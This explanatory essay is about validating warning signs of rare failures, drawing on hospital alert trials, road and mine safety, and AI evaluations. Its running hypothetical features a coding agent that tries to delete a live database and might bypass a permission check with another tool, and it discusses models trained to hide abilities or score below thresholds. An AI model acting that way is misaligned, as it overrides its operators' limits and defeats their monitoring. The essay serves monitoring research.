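Even with the best threshold chosen in hindsight, the second sign mostly detected the capability as it arrived. Howe had planned to judge the signs by rank correlation alone and reports that this was a mistake. Rank correlation, like AUROC in the earlier tests, didn't measure how much warning the sign gave.

Howe blocked induction in some runs by removing all repetition from the training text, and in others by giving the model only one layer, which is too few for induction. In the first 15 blocked runs, the previous-token sign raised no false alarms. But this was an easy test, because the training text was so simple that nothing besides induction would lead a model to form the previous-token component.

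Howe then tried to trigger false alarms with an artificial language in which the previous token helped predict the next one even without induction. The component formed even in runs where induction was blocked, and the sign raised false alarms on all ten of them. Howe had predicted this and prepared a replacement rule that also required some early improvement in the model's copying at the same check. The new rule raised no false alarms on the ten blocked runs and gave a median of 1,900 steps of warning on ten runs where induction appeared.

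Howe calls the repaired sign's false-alarm rate certified because the sign gave no false alarms in a total of 33 blocked runs. By the same calculation as before, the true rate could still be almost 9%. The lead time was also less stable than it first seemed. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, made the gap between the sign and the capability 2.27 times as long. Across 80 runs, the sign typically appeared about 84% of the way to the capability, and a forecast based on that proportion, fixed before a new test, was correct for all five runs.

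An engineer can also test the triple call for false alarms by making the agent wait for a slow program in a test environment that has no database to delete. If the agent's repeated status checks set off the alarm on every such run, the sign's low false-alarm rate elsewhere depends on the agent rarely having to wait. The engineers could then get many more false alarms if the company's work changed and the agent had to wait more often.

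These methods are hard to apply to the largest models. Howe notes that most capabilities of concern have no known precursor, and that developers train a frontier model once, with no blocked version for comparison.

### Near misses as a substitute for severe failures

Another option is to count milder events. A surrogate is an outcome that investigators measure in place of the one they care about. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the best-known criteria for surrogates in 1989, for medical trials that measure something quick, such as tumour size, instead of survival:

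1. The treatment affects the surrogate.
2. The treatment affects the real outcome.
3. The surrogate is correlated with the real outcome.
4. Among patients with the same surrogate result, the real outcome doesn't depend on who had the treatment.

The last criterion means that the surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect:

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

Suppose a permission check blocks most of the agent's attempts to delete the database, and blocked attempts occur in one run in 500. The engineer could collect 61 of them in about 30,500 runs. The company then gives the agent new instructions, and blocked attempts fall by half. If the agent is trying less often, deletions should fall too. But if it has found another tool that bypasses the check, deletions may rise while blocked attempts fall, in which case the fourth criterion is not met.

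A sign that predicts the surrogate may not predict the severe failure, even if the surrogate and the failure are correlated. For example, some blocked attempts might come from mistyped file names and others from a misunderstanding of the task, and perhaps only attempts caused by a misunderstanding ever get past the check. If triple calls tend to precede mistyped names, they will predict blocked attempts without predicting deletions. Researchers can check only the first of Prentice's criteria without records of the real outcome, so they cannot fully validate a surrogate for a failure that has never happened.

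#### Hard braking and crashes

Road safety researchers have used near misses for decades because crashes on any one stretch of road are rare. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared hard braking, recorded through Google's Android Auto, with ten years of police-reported crashes in California and Virginia. Hard braking appeared on 18 times as many road segments as crashes did. Segments with more hard braking per mile also had higher crash rates, after adjusting for features such as road type and ramps. On one short stretch of California freeway with more than 80 crashes in ten years, the hard-braking rate was over 70 times the state's freeway average.

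This doesn't yet show that hard braking predicts crashes, because the braking data come from September 2025 and the crashes from earlier years. The researchers acknowledge that this mismatch limits their result to things that change slowly, such as road layout. A simple test would be to rank roads by hard braking in 2025 and then count their crashes in 2026. The relationship also varied by state, with a coefficient of 0.23 in Virginia and only 0.02 in California, so a braking threshold from one might not suit the other. *Evaluating Harsh Braking Events as a Surrogate Measure of Crash Risk* (2026) likewise concludes only that braking data can complement crash records.

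Li and colleagues cite two conditions that earlier researchers set for using near-crashes in this way: the milder and more serious events should have similar causes, and their frequencies should be strongly correlated. Their own study tests only the second condition.

#### The dispute over the accident pyramid

Workplace safety has an older version of this argument. In the 1930s, Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, proposed that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Safety managers drew this as a triangle or pyramid, and many concluded that reducing minor accidents would also prevent deaths. Heinrich's original records have been lost.

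Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich’s Safety Triangle*, tested whether milder events at 27,446 American mines predicted a death at the same mine the next year. The odds ratios below show how many times the odds of a death rose with each additional event:

| Event in the previous year | On its own | Adjusted for hours worked and the other events |
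|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 |
| Reportable event without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

A mine where people work more hours has more events of every kind, which can make the middle column seem to support the pyramid. After the adjustment, ordinary injuries no longer predicted deaths. Disabling injuries still did, and so did events without injury, though only slightly. The events without injury included roof falls, gas explosions and floods, any of which could have killed someone. They may be better surrogates than a cut hand because they share a cause with fatal accidents.

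Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, found no discernible association between deaths and the total recordable incident rate (TRIR), which is the number of injuries needing more than first aid per 200,000 hours worked. The construction magazine ENR reports that they concluded lowering TRIR is no substitute for reducing the risk of the worst accidents. They worked with ten construction companies and reported data covering more than 3 trillion hours of work over 17 years. That is hard to believe for ten companies, since it would take about 88 million full-time workers.

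Their statistical argument doesn't depend on that total. A company with one injury in 200,000 hours of work has a rate of 1.0, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.18 to 5.66. Narrowing that interval to between 0.95 and 1.05 would take about 300 million hours. A surrogate has to be common enough to measure, and at many companies even recordable injuries are too rare.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. TRIR already divides injuries by hours worked, and ordinary injuries predicted little at the mines once Yorio and Moore accounted for hours. In a later article, Moore argues that a company can still use counts of milder incidents to identify the operations most likely to have a severe one. Those counts are reasonable for deciding where to send inspectors, because a large mine is more likely to have a death, but they don't show that preventing minor injuries such as cut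 hands would prevent deaths.

An AI company could apply this by counting events according to how much harm they could have done. If a permission check stops an agent from deleting a live database, that event is a better stand-in for a real deletion than a typo the agent leaves in a comment, even though neither does any damage.

### Extrapolating from common failures to rare ones

A prompt that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one on the thousandth attempt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five open models, without tricks to get around the models' safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests.

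Each prompt therefore has its own probability of producing the failure, and that probability can serve as a warning sign before any failure occurs. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the highest probabilities in a small set of prompts to forecast the highest in a much larger set. They convert each probability *p* to a score:

score = −log(−log p)

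If Q(n) is the score that one prompt in *n* exceeds, the method assumes that, for large *n*, Q(n) rises in a straight line with log *n*. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it. In practice, writing *p* as 10 to a negative power, each tenfold increase in prompts shrinks the exponent by the same factor. Suppose the exponent shrinks by a third each time:

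| Number of prompts | Exponent | Probability for the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | About 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | About 1 in 60 |

A developer who tested 1,000 prompts once each would almost certainly see no failures. The extrapolation would still show that 100,000 users might include one whose prompt fails one time in 60.

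To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write up to 100,000 prompts asking how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with the results of simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. In most of these tests, they defined the failure as one particular harmful sentence, because its probability can be calculated without sampling thousands of answers.

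The new method's forecast for the riskiest prompt was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but its average error was a factor of about 50 because some forecasts were far off. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also gave false reassurance more often, underestimating the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the new method. In 75% of cases in a smaller test with sampled answers, the new method correctly forecast whether any prompt would fail more than half the time.

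These deployments were all simulated. The largest were about a thousand times the size of the test set, while a popular model may answer billions of prompts. The simulated users also asked the kinds of questions already in the test set, whereas real attackers change their approach when one fails. Researchers can't forecast failures from an untried kind of attack by fitting a straight line to results from familiar prompts.

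Measuring small probabilities also takes a lot of sampling. Angell and colleagues reduce it by altering the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, which produces harmful answers more often. They then weight each harmful answer *x* by how likely the original model was to give it:

estimated probability = (1 ÷ k) × sum over harmful answers of [P(x, original) ÷ P(x, unsafe)]

Here *k* is the number of answers sampled from the unsafe version. If 200 of 1,000 answers are harmful, and the original model is 2,000 times less likely to give each of those 200, the estimate is 200 ÷ 2,000 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

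The unsafe version has to fail in the same ways as the original, because the sample will probably miss any kind of harmful answer that the unsafe version almost never gives. The check is also weak for very rare failures. The researchers compared their estimates with 10,000 ordinary samples, and by the rule of three, a prompt that produced no harmful answers in those samples could still have a failure rate of 3 in 10,000. Small changes in wording also shifted the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one prompt is of little use for predicting the failure rate when another user words it differently.

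### Capability thresholds as warnings of catastrophe

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published safety frameworks with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company commits to stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. In its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind called the tests for its thresholds "early warning evaluations".

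As a claim about prediction, a threshold has several links, and some are much easier to test than others:

| Claim | Possible test |
|---|---|
| A model with the ability will score above the threshold | Train models to have the ability but hide it, then see whether the test finds it |
| A model above the threshold can help in practice | Have novices attempt a harmless version of the task with and without the model |
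| Models that can help make a catastrophe more likely | Compare how often catastrophes follow the release of models above and below the threshold |

The first two tests use induced cases and surrogates, with the limits described above. They also need traps, such as a model that knows enough vocabulary to pass a multiple-choice test on viruses but can't guide anyone through laboratory work. If the test flags that model, it is measuring vocabulary knowledge.

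Nobody can run the third test, because no such catastrophe has happened. If companies released 100 models above a threshold without a catastrophe, the chance per model could still be as high as 3%, by the rule of three. That limit assumes that the models are interchangeable, but later models are likely to be more capable and to have more users.

A threshold can still be useful without the third link if the catastrophe is impossible without the ability. Every catastrophe of that kind would then come after some model had gained the ability, so a test that reliably detected the ability would miss none of them. But this argument doesn't establish a PPV, because most models with the ability might never contribute to a catastrophe. It also doesn't guarantee any lead time, because a company that tests only before release could discover that a model had crossed the threshold months earlier, while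 its own staff were already using it. To call the threshold an early warning, the company would have to show that its tests leave enough time to put the safeguards in place.

### Whether to act on an unvalidated sign

If validating a sign takes 61 failures, nobody should insist on validating a sign of catastrophe before acting on it. The net benefit calculation also favours acting on weak evidence when the harm is extreme. Suppose delaying a release after a false alarm costs $10 million, and delaying it after a true alarm averts a loss of $1 trillion. Delaying is then worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe after an alarm is above about 1 in 100,000. If delaying averts only one in ten catastrophes, the chance must be above about 1 in 10,000.

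But this argument can justify acting on almost any sign. Even a useless sign passes if the loss is large enough and the catastrophe is likely enough without it. If the chance is 1 in 1,000 whether or not the alarm goes off, the company should delay every release. A sign matters only if it moves the probability across the cutoff, and an unvalidated sign might not. Failure could even be less likely when the sign appears, as it was with errors in some of the coding agents that Ma and colleagues studied.

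False alarms also do harm beyond the $10 million. After several delays that turned up nothing, staff may stop taking the alarm seriously, as hospital staff have done. The company may also remove the sign without reducing the risk, by training its next model to score below the threshold.

An alarm from a plausible but unvalidated sign is a good reason to run more tests, restrict access for a while or postpone a release by a few weeks, because the company can reverse these steps. Abandoning a model permanently needs stronger evidence. The absence of an alarm isn't a reason to remove other safeguards, because nobody has been able to measure how often the sign would miss a failure.

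A company that acts on such a sign can also learn from it by writing down beforehand which results from the extra tests would make the alarm a false one. If ten alarms in a row led to closer tests that found no dangerous ability, the company would have good evidence that the threshold was too low, even though no catastrophe had ever happened.

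## Finding out whether acting on the warning helps

A warning can correctly identify the cases in danger without improving their outcomes. The review *Predicting Patient Deterioration* describes a randomized trial, published in 2013, in which Bailey and colleagues tested an early warning score on 19,116 patients at an American hospital. The alerts were highly specific for death and transfer to intensive care. But when the system sent them to the nurse manager in real time, flagged patients were just as likely to die or go to intensive care as flagged patients in the control group.

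Suppose a program responds to the triple call by telling the agent to try something else. The message may arrive after the agent has started its faulty repair. It may arrive in time but have no effect, because the agent has no better approach to try. Or it may turn the agent away from an approach that was about to succeed. A silent test can't reveal any of this because nobody acts on the alarms, so someone has to compare outcomes with and without the response.

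### Runs rescued and runs broken

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give a condition for when intervening does more good than harm. It uses three rates:

- *p* is the share of runs that fail without the intervention.
- *r* is the share of those failing runs that the intervention rescues.
- *d* is the share of the succeeding runs that the intervention disrupts, so that they fail.

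Out of *N* runs, *pN* would fail, and the intervention rescues *r* × *pN* of them. The other (1 − *p*)*N* would succeed, and it breaks *d* × (1 − *p*)*N* of those. The success rate therefore changes by:

p × r − (1 − p) × d

This is positive when p × r is greater than d − p × d, which rearranges to:

p > d ÷ (r + d)

Of the 575 flagged runs in the running example, 80 would fail, so *p*, which here is the positive predictive value (PPV), is 13.9%. Suppose the message rescues half of the failing runs (*r* = 50%) and breaks one in ten of the healthy ones (*d* = 10%). The threshold is then 0.10 ÷ 0.60, or 16.7%. Because *p* is below it, the message does more harm than good, rescuing 40 runs and breaking about 50. The message is five times as likely to rescue a failing run as to break a healthy one, but about six times as many of the flagged runs are healthy. To break even, *d* would have to fall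 to about 8% or *r* rise to about 62%.

The same alarm was worth using when an engineer spent 10 minutes checking each flagged run, because a false alarm wasted 10 minutes but left the repair intact. Whether an alarm is worth using therefore depends on what people or programs do when it goes off, and it needs to be tested again if that response changes.

### An accurate critic that made agents worse

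Vasudev and colleagues at the AI company Writer trained a small language model, which they call a critic, to predict from each step of a run whether the agent would fail. On tasks it hadn't seen in training, the critic's AUROC was 0.94.

They then let the critic interrupt agents built on three language models whenever it estimated the probability of failure at above 60%, up to three times per run. They tried rollbacks, which undid the agent's last action and let it try again, and warnings, which left the action in place but added a message asking the agent to reconsider. They tested each with and without recalibrating the critic's probabilities, making four versions.

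The agents worked on three benchmarks. HotPotQA consists of questions that require facts from several documents, GAIA of assistant tasks that can involve the web and other tools, and ALFWorld of simulated household chores. These are the success rates:

| Benchmark | Model | Agent alone | With the critic (range of four versions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
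| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

Even the best version cut MiniMax's success on HotPotQA by about 26 percentage points, while GLM lost between 0 and 4 points on the same questions. Intervention helped only on ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed anyway. The largest gain was 2.8 points, for Qwen with the uncalibrated warning (p = 0.014). That gain is borderline because it is the best of four versions, and the correction for multiple tests that the paper describes would require a p-value of 0.0125 or less.

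In every HotPotQA run that the critic broke, the agent alone would have answered correctly almost at once. One question asked for a Cantonese slang term that can mean "ghost man" and also refers to Westerners. Without the critic, Qwen immediately gave the correct answer, "gweilo". With the critic, it was interrupted three times and then answered in Chinese characters, which counted as wrong. MiniMax often used up its steps on repeated rollbacks, so the share of HotPotQA runs that ended with no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

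Vasudev and colleagues therefore advise against interrupting an agent in its first two steps, but this advice won't suit every task. On ALFWorld, a version of the rollback that acted only later in the run lowered Qwen's success rate from 5.8% to 4.3%.

#### Was the critic or the agent to blame?

The paper concludes that an agent's reaction to being interrupted matters more than the critic's accuracy. Its evidence that the reaction matters is good. When the researchers replaced the standard warning with an explanation written for the particular case, Qwen's success on HotPotQA rose from 50% to 54%, but MiniMax's fell from 37% to 25%. They also estimated that a perfect critic, which interrupted only failing runs, would raise success on HotPotQA by only 4 to 8 points, because the agents seldom recovered.

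But the same estimate shows how much harm false alarms caused. With a perfect critic, MiniMax would have gained 4 points instead of losing 26.

The real critic raised many false alarms despite its high AUROC. In one set of 100 HotPotQA questions, Qwen got 42 wrong without the critic, yet the critic used all three of its interruptions on 78. At least 36 of those 78 were therefore questions that Qwen would have answered correctly on its own. In another comparison, Qwen's success rate was 51% with the critic, 49% with random interruptions at the same rate, and 57% with no interruptions. The AUROC came from scoring individual steps, so it was a poor guide to how often the critic would interrupt runs that would have succeeded.

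The study's counts of rescued and broken runs are harder to use than its success rates. The paper lists 66 rescued runs and 31 broken ones for Qwen across HotPotQA and GAIA, which would be a net gain, but Qwen's success rate fell on both benchmarks. This discrepancy doesn't affect the condition itself, which is only arithmetic, but it makes these values of *r* and *d* too unreliable to use for another system.

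### What a pilot of 50 tasks can show

Developers can estimate the three rates for their own agent before they deploy an intervention. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running 50 to 100 tasks both with and without the intervention, and deploying it only if *p* exceeds the threshold by a safety margin.

They tried this with Qwen on 50 ALFWorld tasks. The intervention rescued about 12% of the failing runs and broke about 56% of the successful ones, so the threshold was 0.56 ÷ 0.68, or 82%. Qwen alone failed 89% of the time, which is above the threshold. The expected change in the success rate was:

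0.893 × 0.12 − 0.107 × 0.56 = +0.047

The intervention turned more than half of Qwen's successes into failures but still produced a net gain, because Qwen had so few successes to lose. The rollback gained 4.7 points in the pilot but only 1 to 2 points in the full test on 202 tasks.

A pilot this small can't measure *d* well when most runs fail. If the researchers ran each of the 50 tasks three times, as they did in most of their experiments, about 16 runs succeeded without the critic, and the intervention broke 9 of them. The 95% confidence interval for 9 out of 16 is 33% to 77%, which puts the threshold anywhere from 73% to 87%, even if *r* is exactly 12%. The observed failure rate of 89% is barely above that range.

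The running example has the opposite problem. When 1% of runs fail, 50 randomly chosen runs have a 61% chance of including no failures, in which case the engineer couldn't estimate *r*. Using 50 flagged runs would be better, but only about 7 of those would be failures.

Chance also affects both rates, because an agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next without any intervention. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that always picking the better of two runs without intervention would raise Qwen's success on HotPotQA from 57% to 68%. So on about 11% of questions, the first run would fail and the second succeed, and the reverse would happen about as often. A pilot that compares one run with the critic to one without can count these chance changes as rescues and disruptions, which makes both *r* and *d* look larger, although the changes roughly cancel out in the overall success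 rate. The developer can measure this effect by also running the agent twice without the critic.

Finally, a pilot's results apply only to the kind of task it used. Vasudev and colleagues expect rates measured on question answering to be unreliable for coding.

If the pilot shows that *d* is larger than *r*, they suggest running the agent twice without intervening and choosing the better result. Always choosing the better result would have added 7 to 11 points on HotPotQA. It is often difficult to tell which result is better, but the company in the running example could submit whichever repair passes the project's tests.

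### Randomized trials in hospitals

Hospitals have tested responses to warnings on a much larger scale. Parshuram, Dryden-Palmer and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of a pediatric early warning system on all-cause mortality*, report the EPOCH trial of a score for children. Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, report SCREEN, a trial of a sepsis alert in Saudi Arabia. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes a trial of CONCERN, a machine-learning score based on nurses' records. All three trials randomized whole hospitals, wards or units, not individual patients:

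| Trial | What staff received | Comparison | Size | Effect on deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPOCH | A score, a chart and advice on when to call for help | Hospitals with no score | 144,539 discharges, 21 hospitals | None found (adjusted odds ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.61–1.69) |
| SCREEN | An alert to the patient's nurse and physician | The same alert, hidden | 60,055 patients, 5 hospitals | 15% lower risk after adjustment (7–23%) |
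| CONCERN | An hourly risk score that the whole care team could see | Usual care | 60,893 hospital encounters, 74 units | About 36% lower risk after adjustment |

#### EPOCH

The children's score did change how staff acted. Hospitals with the score had 0.50 late admissions to intensive care per 1,000 patient-days, compared with 0.84 in hospitals without it. After adjustment, the rate was 23% lower with the score. But fewer than 2 in 1,000 children died in either group, which left little room to reduce deaths. The confidence interval for the effect on deaths is also wide enough to include a large benefit or a large harm. Halpern, quoted by HCPLive on the trial, thought there may have been too few deaths to show a difference.

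#### SCREEN

The Saudi result depends heavily on the adjustment. The raw death rates were 3.2% with the alert visible and 3.1% with it hidden, according to a summary by Critical Care Reviews.

The reason is the trial's design, called a stepped wedge. Every ward starts with the alert hidden, and groups of wards switch to the visible alert in random order until all of them have it. Most of the patients with visible alerts were therefore treated later in the trial, which ran from October 2019 to July 2021. COVID-19 was more common by then, and 11.8% of patients with visible alerts had it on admission, compared with 5.2% of those with hidden alerts. If deaths were rising in all wards while the alert was being introduced, a useful alert could look useless in the raw figures. The researchers therefore had to adjust for the period, and the accuracy of the result depends on how well they modeled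 changes in the death rate over time. Sensible Medicine criticized the published article for not discussing the raw difference.

Some harms also increased. After adjustment, patients on wards with visible alerts had 30% higher odds of a new *Clostridioides difficile* infection, which antibiotics can bring on, and 20% higher odds of starting kidney replacement therapy.

#### CONCERN

A warning that comes after someone has noticed a problem can still help if that person isn't the one who can act on it. For example, the CONCERN score is based partly on how often and when nurses check a patient, because nurses check more often when they are worried. A nurse has to be suspicious first, so the score should do poorly if it is judged by how far ahead of people it detects a problem. But it can alert the rest of the team to one nurse's suspicion.

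Patients monitored with CONCERN were about 25% more likely to move to intensive care, but their risk of death went down. An engineer who measured success by fewer transfers would have called the trial a failure.

When the results came out, *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%* (Becker's Hospital Review) reported an 11.2% reduction in length of stay. But *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a corrected figure of about 4%.

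#### The wider evidence

Yin and colleagues reviewed 28 randomized trials of hospital monitoring and found no type of system that clearly reduced deaths. These are the odds of death compared with standard care, where a figure below 1 favours the system:

| Type of system | Odds ratio | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts based on fixed rules | 0.91 | 0.35–2.30 |
| Alerts based on predictive models | 1.22 | 0.61–2.31 |
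| Continuous monitoring of vital signs | 0.70 | 0.36–1.29 |

The intervals are wide because this analysis included only six trials, with 13,716 observations in total. It left out both SCREEN, which counted deaths over a longer period, and CONCERN. Adding SCREEN narrowed the interval for rule-based alerts to 0.53–1.41, which is still too wide to settle the question. The review gives a hospital no good reason to prefer a predictive model to a simple rule, but it doesn't show that these systems are useless.

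### Why the trials disagree

The response to the alert is an obvious possible explanation. In SCREEN, the alert went to the two people treating the patient. NEJM Journal Watch reports that they had training and that the hospitals expected them to acknowledge each alert. Nurses acknowledged alerts for 73% of flagged patients. Of the flagged patients, 14.4% got intravenous fluids within 12 hours, compared with 6.8% when the alert was hidden. In Bailey's trial, the alert went to a manager, who would have had to pass it on.

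Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, sent abnormal vital signs straight to a rapid response team, a group of staff who treat emergencies on the wards. Deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients (8.1%) to 147 among 2,263 (6.5%). The study compared one period with an earlier one, so the fall could be due to other changes at the hospital rather than to alerting people who could treat the patient. Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system*, make the same criticism of most earlier studies of electronic scoring.

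A trial's result also depends on the usual care the alert is compared with, because an alert can add little where staff already spot most deteriorating patients. Every hospital in EPOCH had physicians present around the clock, so their usual care may have been hard to improve on.

A trial can also show that a warning improves an intermediate step without showing that it improves the final outcome. In a Thai trial described in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% in the other group. This shows that the alert changed what staff did, but not that more patients survived.

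None of these explanations has firm support, because the trials differ in many ways at once. To learn whether the recipient matters, a hospital would have to randomly assign wards to send the same alert to either the manager or the rapid response team.

### Prompt responses are not a randomized comparison

The best-known favourable result for a sepsis alert comes from a non-randomized study of TREWS, a machine-learning alert developed at Johns Hopkins and used at five hospitals. The researchers studied 6,877 patients with sepsis and compared those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with the rest. According to the summary in *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, the patients with prompt confirmation had a death rate 3.3 percentage points lower after adjustment, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

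Scientific American reported this as the algorithm cutting the hospital death rate from sepsis by 18%. A 2026 commentary, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, calls the study a trial that showed reduced mortality. But the study compared fast and slow responses to an alert, rather than care with and without the alert. Clinicians may respond faster when the ward is quiet or when the patient's symptoms are typical, and either could improve survival even if the alert had no effect. The researchers did adjust for differences, but only those they had measured.

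The same mistake is easy to make with an AI system. Suppose flagged runs fail 5% of the time on easy tasks and 25% of the time on hard ones, and engineers mostly answer the alarms on easy tasks because those take less time. Runs with an answered alarm will then fail less often than runs with an ignored one, even if the engineers do nothing useful, and someone reading the log could wrongly conclude that answering alarms prevents failures.

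A randomized trial avoids this by comparing everyone assigned to see the alarm with everyone assigned not to, whether or not they responded. If engineers ignore half of the alarms, perhaps from alarm fatigue, the measured effect reflects that.

### Randomizing an alarm on an AI system

SCREEN is a good model for a trial of the triple call. According to *Statistical analysis plan for the Stepped-wedge Cluster Randomized trial*, the alert ran in the background on every ward, and random assignment decided only whether staff could see it. *Wearable Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Study (WARD-AMS) to Detect Clinical Deterioration*, a protocol for a London trial of 200 patients, uses the same idea. Every patient wears the sensors, but only half are in the alerting group.

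Computing the alarm for every run lets the engineer compare flagged runs whose alarm triggered a response with flagged runs whose alarm stayed hidden. The comparison is fair because both groups are treated the same until the first alarm. Later alarms can't be compared this way, because the response to the first may have prevented or caused them. The engineer should also check unflagged runs for side effects, such as delays while engineers attend to alarms elsewhere.

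#### Choosing what to randomize

The main design choice is whether to randomize runs, users or teams. It depends on who or what reacts to the alarm:

| What reacts | Randomize | How the effect could still spread |
|---|---|---|
| A program that interrupts the agent | Runs | Runs share files, memory or a computing budget |
| A user who sees a warning | Users | Colleagues share an account or talk about the warnings |
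| Engineers who watch many runs | Teams | Engineers move between teams or cover for each other |

If the company randomized runs while the same engineers watched all of them, the engineers would soon learn from the visible alarms that repeated calls are suspicious. They would start to spot repeated calls in runs with hidden alarms too, and the alarm would look less useful than it was.

People can also undermine the assignment by moving cases between groups. Yin and colleagues judged the CoMET trial to be at high risk of bias partly because clinicians moved patients who seemed sicker to beds where the risk display was on. In SCREEN, nurses acknowledged alerts for 12% of flagged patients whose alerts should have been hidden, probably in part because patients changed wards. An AI company would have the same problem if engineers sent their hardest bugs to the team with the alarms. It could prevent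 this by assigning each bug to a team before anyone reads it.

Randomizing larger units reduces spillover but requires more runs, because runs within a team resemble each other. The number of runs goes up by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of runs per team, and ρ, the intracluster correlation, measures how similar runs on the same team are. It ranges from 0, when they are no more alike than runs on different teams, to 1, when they are identical. With 500 flagged runs per team and a ρ of only 0.01, the trial needs about six times as many runs. It also needs a reasonable number of teams, because if there are only two, any difference between the teams could look like an effect of the alarm.

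If every team insists on getting the alarm, the company can use a stepped-wedge design, which randomizes the order in which teams get it. But the company may also update the agent during the rollout. The analysis would then have to separate the effect of the alarm from that of the update, much as SCREEN had to deal with COVID-19.

#### How many runs the trial needs

Suppose the company randomly assigns half of all runs to have a program interrupt the agent after a triple call. With the rates assumed earlier (r = 50% and d = 10%), interrupting would lower the success rate of flagged runs from 86.1% to 84.4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, the engineer would need about 7,200 flagged runs in each group. Since 5.75% of runs are flagged, collecting that many would take about 250,000 runs, or 50 days at 5,000 runs a day.

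A gentler interruption that broke only 2% of healthy runs would raise the success rate to 91.3%. The engineer could detect that increase with about 570 flagged runs per group, which would take four days. So the company should decide in advance how large a benefit would justify the intervention, and plan the trial to detect a benefit of that size. If the trial finds no such benefit, the company can leave the intervention off without knowing whether the true effect is zero or slightly negative.

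A third group, in which the program interrupts runs just as often but at random moments, would show whether the alarm's timing matters. In the HotPotQA comparison, random interruptions did only slightly worse than the critic's. If interruptions help and random ones help just as much, the developer could drop the critic and keep the interruptions.

#### Copying a run at the moment of the alarm

Unlike a hospital, an AI developer can save the state of a run when the alarm goes off, make several copies, and let half of them continue undisturbed while a program interrupts the others. Both halves then have the same task, history and mistakes. With ten copies of each kind, the developer can see how often the result changes by chance, which a single pair of runs can't show.

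This works only if the agent's surroundings can be copied too. A code repository in a test environment is easy to copy, but a customer waiting for an answer is not. Copying also can't test how engineers respond, because an engineer who has seen one copy knows what is coming in the next. For an automatic response, though, copying is probably the quickest way to estimate *r* and *d*. The company could then run a smaller live trial to check that the response works equally well outside the test environment.

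## Retesting when the model or its use changes

A warning sign can pass every test and then stop working because the cases change, because people act on its alarms, or because developers train the AI model against it. Acting on the alarms causes the most confusion, because it can make a good sign look bad and a harmful one look good.

### When the cases change

In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused its alerts from the first Epic Sepsis Model because nurses were reporting too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts at Michigan and in three other health systems, using the same threshold throughout and at most one alert per patient per day:

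| | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients flagged | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but that explains only part of the rise in the share of patients flagged. If all 953 flagged patients had stayed and only unflagged ones had left, the share would have reached 14%. The rest of the increase came from 410 extra alerts a day.

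Wong and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, so nobody can tell from these figures whether the model got worse. More than a quarter of hospitalized COVID-19 patients in the first wave died or needed intensive care, so many of the extra alerts may have correctly identified patients in danger. Even a correct alert could have prompted the wrong treatment, because many hospitals had designed their response to sepsis around bacterial infections.

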